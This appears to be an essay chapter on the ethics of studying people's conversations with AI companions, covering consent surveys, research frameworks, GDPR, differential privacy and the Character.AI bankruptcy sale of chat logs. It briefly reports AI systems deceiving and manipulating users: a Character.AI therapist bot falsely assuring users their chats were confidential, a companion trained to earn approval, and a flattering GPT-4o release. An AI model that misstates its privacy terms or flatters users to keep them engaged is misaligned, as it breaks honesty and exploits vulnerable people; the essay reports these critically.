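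Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, and 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. Overall, respondents considered these conversations more sensitive than emails but less sensitive than texts and phone calls. Even so, 47% had discussed health with ChatGPT and 27% had used it for mental-health support.

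Each person then read 30 short scenarios in which somebody shared their ChatGPT conversations. The researchers randomly varied the recipient, the country, the purpose, the kind of conversation, whether anyone had asked or told the user, whether the data were anonymous, and whether they still contained identifying details. Participants rated how appropriate each use was from 0 to 100, with 50 as neutral.

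| Change to the scenario | Effect on the rating | Distinguishable from chance |
|---|---|---|
| User not told, instead of asked for consent | −4.2 | Yes |
| User told, instead of asked for consent | −0.4 | No |
| Identifying details left in | −2.0 | Yes |
| Data not anonymised | −1.4 | Yes |
| For personalised advertising, instead of improving AI for users | −0.7 | No |
| For studying AI's risks to society, instead of improving AI for users | +0.4 | No |
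| Shared with a big technology company, instead of a hospital | +1.3 | No |

These results don't support the hope that people will welcome a study because its purpose is good. The experiment could have missed differences of two or three points between purposes, but it should have detected large ones. Safeguards didn't make people welcome a study either. The average rating was only about 41 even when a hospital asked for consent and received anonymous data.

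Tran and colleagues emphasise consent, but their data are better evidence for informing people than for asking their permission. Asking in advance scored less than half a point higher than only informing them, and the true difference is probably no more than two points.

Contextual integrity treats recipient and purpose as central, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that neither had any effect. People may object to nearly all sharing of their chats, or they may have tired of reading 30 similar paragraphs with seven changing details and stopped reading closely. The same people distinguished between uses when asked simpler questions. They were fairly willing to let a chatbot use their chat history to give them more personal answers (63 out of 100), but not to let anyone use it to make their social media posts more popular (27).

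### Facebook's experiment

In January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 people for a week, hiding some positive posts from one group and some negative posts from another. Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academics with ties to Cornell University, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, published the results in 2014 as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word in every thousand they wrote.

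The effect was tiny, but the publication caused an outcry. In the paper, accepting Facebook's data policy counted as "informed consent for this research". Journalists then found that Facebook had added research to the policy's list of uses four months after the experiment. Cornell's ethics board had decided it didn't need to review the study, because Facebook had run the experiment and the academics had worked only with the results. The journal published an expression of concern. Its editor accepted that a private company had no duty to follow the Common Rule, the main US regulation on research with people, but doubted that the study had fully respected the principles of consent and the right to opt out.

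The Common Rule applies to research that the federal government conducts or funds, and many universities apply it to all their research on people. It does not cover a company that studies its own users with its own money. An academic partner who receives only totals often falls outside the rule too, because she never obtains identifiable information. Sharing only totals best protects users' privacy, but it can also remove the study from independent review.

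Unlike Facebook's experiment, most research on intimate logs doesn't change what people experience, because it counts conversations they would have had anyway. A live test of a new model is closer to Facebook's experiment. When Meta gave some users a chatbot that it had trained to earn more hearts, it changed how a companion behaved towards people who hadn't agreed to take part in an experiment.

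A serious defence of such tests is that companies constantly change their products without asking anyone, as OpenAI did when it gave a flattering version of GPT-4o to everybody. Releasing a change to half the users first exposes fewer people and shows whether it does harm. Michelle Meyer and colleagues found in 2019 that people often object to a randomised comparison of two policies even when they would accept either policy for everyone. That objection is hard to justify when nobody knows which policy is better, but much easier when the company already suspects that one version will make lonely people harder to satisfy elsewhere and runs the test to see how much longer they stay.

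### Three frameworks and one study

Suppose the company behind Irene's assistant wants to know how many people come to depend on it. Without asking its users, the company links a year of conversations from a million accounts and has a language model sort them. Nobody reads the conversations, and the company publishes only totals.

American ethics boards would start from the Belmont Report, which a national commission published in 1979. Its first principle, respect for persons, favours asking users for consent because they can decide for themselves, and giving extra protection to those less able to do so. The second, beneficence, requires researchers to weigh benefits against harms, and here it may favour not asking. If the most dependent users are the most likely to refuse, a study of volunteers could miss the harm researchers are looking for. The report has no rule for ranking these two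 principles. US regulations let a board waive consent if, among other conditions, the risk is minimal and the research would not be practicable otherwise, but this company doesn't have to go to a board. The third principle, justice, concerns who bears the burdens of research and who benefits. Lonely people would supply most of the evidence in this study, and they would gain nothing if the company used it to make the assistant harder to leave.

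The Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012, adapts these principles to research on computers and networks. It adds respect for law and the public interest, which includes being open about methods and answerable for results. Researchers should also identify everyone a study could affect, including Marta, even though she has never used the assistant. But the same analysis might legally need no permission in one country and explicit consent in another, and the accounts come from both.

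The Association of Internet Researchers (AoIR) is more flexible. Its guidelines, whose third edition dates from 2019, consist largely of questions to ask at each stage of a project, and they set a stricter duty of care the more vulnerable people are. AoIR accepts that researchers may be unable to ask everyone in a very large dataset for consent, and suggests that they later ask anyone they want to quote. Under this approach, the company could count Irene's conversations without asking her, but would need her permission to print a line of them. Someone who applies the principle of respect for persons strictly would say that the company should have asked her before counting them.

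Public material needs similar care. Kieserman and colleagues scraped about 5.76 million character descriptions from Character.AI, where characters are public unless the creator changes a setting. Of these, 2,889 were "unlisted", so their creators apparently wanted a smaller audience. The study also used posts from a small Reddit forum for people who described themselves as addicted. The researchers merged these with posts on the same subject from larger forums to make it harder to identify anyone.

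All three frameworks give little guidance on training the assistant. The Belmont Report defines research as work designed to produce general knowledge. If the company published nothing and used its analysis only to retrain the assistant, an ethics board would probably regard that as ordinary business. Users would then lose the protection of research ethics when the company made the most use of their conversations. The frameworks also say little about researchers whose employer designed the companion that participants confide in.

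### People who never agreed to anything

Irene once told the assistant that Marta had sat with their mother every night for a year. That sentence contains information about the mother's health, and neither the mother nor Marta has agreed to any terms of service.

American regulators faced a similar problem around 2000, when a man opened a questionnaire that Virginia Commonwealth University had sent to his adult daughter for a twin study and found questions about his own medical history. The regulators concluded that the university's ethics board should have considered whether relatives were research subjects too. A log of intimate conversations with an AI contains far more about relatives than a questionnaire does, and the user may have written it while angry with them.

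European law is stricter about such material. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) puts information about health, sex life, sexual orientation, religion or political opinions in special categories, which a company may process only under a few exceptions that don't include legitimate interests. The most relevant exceptions are explicit consent, and scientific research that has a basis in EU or national law and proper safeguards. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that information counts even if it reveals such facts only indirectly, so it wouldn't matter that Irene never named her mother's illness. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a further exception for sensitive data that remain in AI training sets despite efforts to keep them out.

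Irene can give explicit consent for herself but not for her mother. A company that gets a person's data from someone else must normally tell that person, unless doing so would take disproportionate effort. Contacting everyone users mention certainly would, and it would also reveal to Marta that her sister discusses her with a machine every night. Limiting what researchers extract protects people better. Researchers studying loyalty need to know that Irene defended a relative, but they don't need to know the relative's illness, job or town, and they should never build a profile of Marta across conversations.

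### Asking someone who is upset or attached

Consent requires that a person understand the request and be free to refuse it. Companions can undermine the first condition by giving false information about their own terms, because a user who believes them has no reason to look up the actual policy. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) describes a test by two consumer groups in which a Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist said, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reports a similar finding by the US Justice Department's bankruptcy office. The chatbot told users who asked that it was a "confidential space" and would share nothing without their permission, although the company's policy allowed disclosure.

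Attachment threatens the second condition. Many people will accept any new terms if refusing means losing a companion they love. Distress has a similar effect, because someone who opens the app after a bad phone call wants to get past the notice. Most lonely or unhappy people can still consent, though, and should not be excluded from research that could help them.

The timing and source of the request matter more. The company could ask Irene by email on a Saturday morning instead of on the screen at ten at night. The assistant should not make the request, because she may find it hard to refuse, just as she finds its closing questions hard to ignore. She should lose nothing by refusing. If she agrees, the company should ask a month later whether she still does, and delete her data from the study if she doesn't.

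### Conversations in a bankruptcy

A user's agreement can also outlast the company she made it with. When Character.AI went into bankruptcy in 2026, it had about 12 million monthly users, who spent an average of two hours a day on the platform. Smalley reports that the Justice Department's office called its privacy policy "ambiguous". The policy, which Character.AI had updated on 1 July while looking for a buyer, allowed the company to transfer personal information if somebody bought it.

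Character.AI planned to auction records from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026). The records included private chats, IP addresses and the company's risk scores for users it had flagged. The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the terms of the sale. A draft sale contract had omitted all nine conditions that a coalition of states had set for user data, according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026).

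The court ordered the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman to give independent advice on what a sale would mean for users, Nguyen (2026) announced for Oregon's Department of Justice in *Keeping Kids Safe*. Companies sometimes object to having an ombudsman. Celsius, a cryptocurrency lender that planned to sell financial data on about 600,000 customers, argued that it didn't need one because the sale would comply with its existing privacy policy, according to *Data Privacy in Bankruptcy*.

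On 2 December 2026 Character.AI announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition had won the auction for its consumer platform with a bid of over $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). Chat histories will move with the platform, but the accounts and data of users under 18 will not. As of 5 December the court had not approved the sale. It has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and Character.AI expects to complete the sale around the end of the month.

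Character.AI insists that this is not a sale of data to a data buyer. Its position has some merit, because a companion transferred without its conversation history would not remember its users, and people have mourned companions after smaller changes. But the agreement that Hong described put no limits on how the buyer could use or pass on the conversations. Smirks and Pangs was registered one day before Character.AI chose it as the initial bidder, and Character.AI asked the court to keep the name of its financial backer confidential. Excluding minors' accounts may also fail to exclude everything minors wrote, since a 19-year-old's account can contain messages she wrote at 16.

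Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Smalley that customers should at least have to opt in to such a transfer. That would be an improvement, but an attached user who had to agree or lose her companion would hardly be choosing freely. She would have a better choice if she could let the new owner run the companion but not study, sell or train on her old conversations. This matters to users of other products too, because OpenAI's European terms allow it to transfer personal data to a successor in a bankruptcy.

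### What the safeguards protect

Aggregating conversations, as Clio does, doesn't stop the company from keeping the originals, and it usually doesn't guarantee a limit on how much an outsider could infer from the totals.

Differential privacy provides one. Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced it in 2006. Take any dataset D, and a second dataset D′ that is the same except that one person's records are missing. A method M of producing results is differentially private if, for every set of possible results S,

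P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one person's presence can change the results. With ε = 1, e^ε is about 2.72, so including Irene can make any result at most 2.72 times as likely. Suppose her employer thinks there is a 10% chance that she is in a study of people who sought help for dependence on AI. Whatever the study publishes, the results can raise that estimate to at most 23%.

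To achieve this for a count of people, the company adds random noise to the count before publishing it. With the standard method and ε = 1, the published count will be within three of the true count 95% of the time, a difference too small to matter in a count of 50,000.

Counting conversations is harder because Irene has sixty a month. If each person can add up to sixty to the total, the noise has to be sixty times as large, and the published figure will be within about 180 of the truth. An error that size would hide a behaviour that appeared in only 100 conversations. A company could keep the noise small by protecting each conversation separately, but ε for Irene's sixty together would then be 60, and the guarantee would be worthless. Repeated studies also weaken the guarantee, since ten sets of results at ε = 1 add up to ε = 10 for anyone who is in all of them.

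Differential privacy also doesn't protect people from conclusions about groups they belong to. If a study found that people who chat every night at ten are usually lonely, an advertiser who knew Irene did this could infer that she was probably lonely, whether or not her data was in the study.

Data donation gives people more control, and some tools let donors redact passages first. *Emotional Risks and Ethical Challenges in AI Companionship* (2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, describes a browser extension and website that let people review, edit and donate their ChatGPT conversations. Nobody submitted any, so the study used the public WildChat dataset instead. This suggests that control alone doesn't attract donors, though it was one student project and may have failed because too few people heard of it. Redaction also removes evidence, since Irene, for example, would probably delete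 the quarrel with Marta, which contains the clearest sign of her loyalty.

Researchers can instead obtain records from a commercial supplier, but consent then depends on what the supplier told people. Two papers from September 2026 show how much accounts of this differ. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (Wang, Bilal and Zaman, 2026) studied more than 84,000 conversations about health and finance from the ChatGPT or Gemini histories of 2,626 Americans. These people had joined through the company Measure Protocol, chosen to contribute their histories for research, and received payment. The researchers received de-identified records and restricted access to them.

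Tannenbaum (2026), in *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations*, used 317 conversations from a database owned by Aiso, a company that helps brands become more visible in AI answers. The description of the data calls them "licensed, consent-based" and de-identified, but doesn't include who asked the users for consent or what they agreed to. Users may have known that their chats would help brands, or may have ticked a box in an unrelated app. Readers have to take this consent on trust, whereas they can assess the consent in the first paper. Journals could easily fix this by requiring authors to print the wording that users saw.

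De-identifying records also limits research, because researchers can't go back to the people in them. Tannenbaum found 67 conversations in which somebody wanted help with a purchase, but none of these users later reported buying anything or giving up. A follow-up question could have established what happened. Removing names doesn't make long records anonymous, either. Saubestre warns that months of detailed chats can still identify a person. A hospital laboratory worker with a sister called Marta and a home town she might return to, for example, wouldn't be hard to find.

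### How asking changes the evidence

Asking for consent changes who is in a study. If a share p of users depend on the assistant, a share a of them agree to take part, and a share b of everyone else agrees, then

share of dependent people in the study = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Suppose that 10% of users are dependent on an AI, and a study includes only users who agree to share their chat logs. If 20% of dependent users and 40% of the others agree, the study's estimate of dependence will be about 5%. If those rates are reversed, it will be about 18%. Either is plausible, because dependent users may be ashamed of their logs or glad that somebody is interested. In Zhang and colleagues' study of Character.AI, users who donated their logs confided more than other users.

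People may also hold back in what they type once they have agreed to share it. Researchers can avoid this by collecting existing histories, as Wang and colleagues did. To measure the effect, a researcher could invite a random half of the volunteers before a given month and the other half after it, then compare what the two groups wrote that month. The comparison could be biased, because people invited afterwards may be less willing to share conversations they didn't know anyone would see.

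Researchers can solve both problems by not asking for consent, but then users are studied without having a say. A compromise is to use totals for everyone and detailed records only from volunteers. The company could publish differentially private counts of how many people talk every night, or mostly after ten, and researchers could weight the volunteers to match. This would correct the sample for habits that appear in the counts, but not for people who don't volunteer because they are ashamed.

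### The case for counting without asking

The best argument for aggregate research without individual consent is that some harms are too rare to find otherwise. Sharma and colleagues measured how often conversations showed severe potential to take over a person's decisions. At that rate, Karnam and colleagues' donated conversations would contain about 23 cases, compared with about 250 in the much larger Claude sample. For much the same reason, public health agencies count infections without asking each patient for consent. If no person reads the conversations, the risk to any one user is small. A company that chose not to study them would still be changing its product, but would know less about which users it was harming.

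Critics reply that using people's conversations for research can be wrong even when it harms no one. Irene told the assistant about her mother to get through an evening, and a company that turns this into data uses her for its own purposes even if she never finds out. The comparison with public health is also weaker than it looks, because health agencies act under laws and answer to the public, while a company chooses its own questions and can keep the answers to itself. A company that uses a classifier to count dependent users in order to protect them could use the same classifier to learn which replies keep them talking.

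The second objection seems stronger, and it concerns oversight more than consent. An outside board could approve the questions before the company runs them and require it to publish the answers, including unwelcome ones. Under those conditions, counting is defensible without asking each user, if the company tells people plainly and lets them opt out. In Tran and colleagues' survey, telling people raised approval nearly as much as asking them did. Approval of most uses was still below neutral, however, so the company couldn't claim that its users were happy about the counting.

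The argument doesn't apply to the other uses. Reading Irene's conversations for research, quoting them or training a model on them exposes her more than including them in a total does, and a company can do all three with volunteers. It should ask for her consent to these uses separately, and shouldn't count a thumbs-up as consent.
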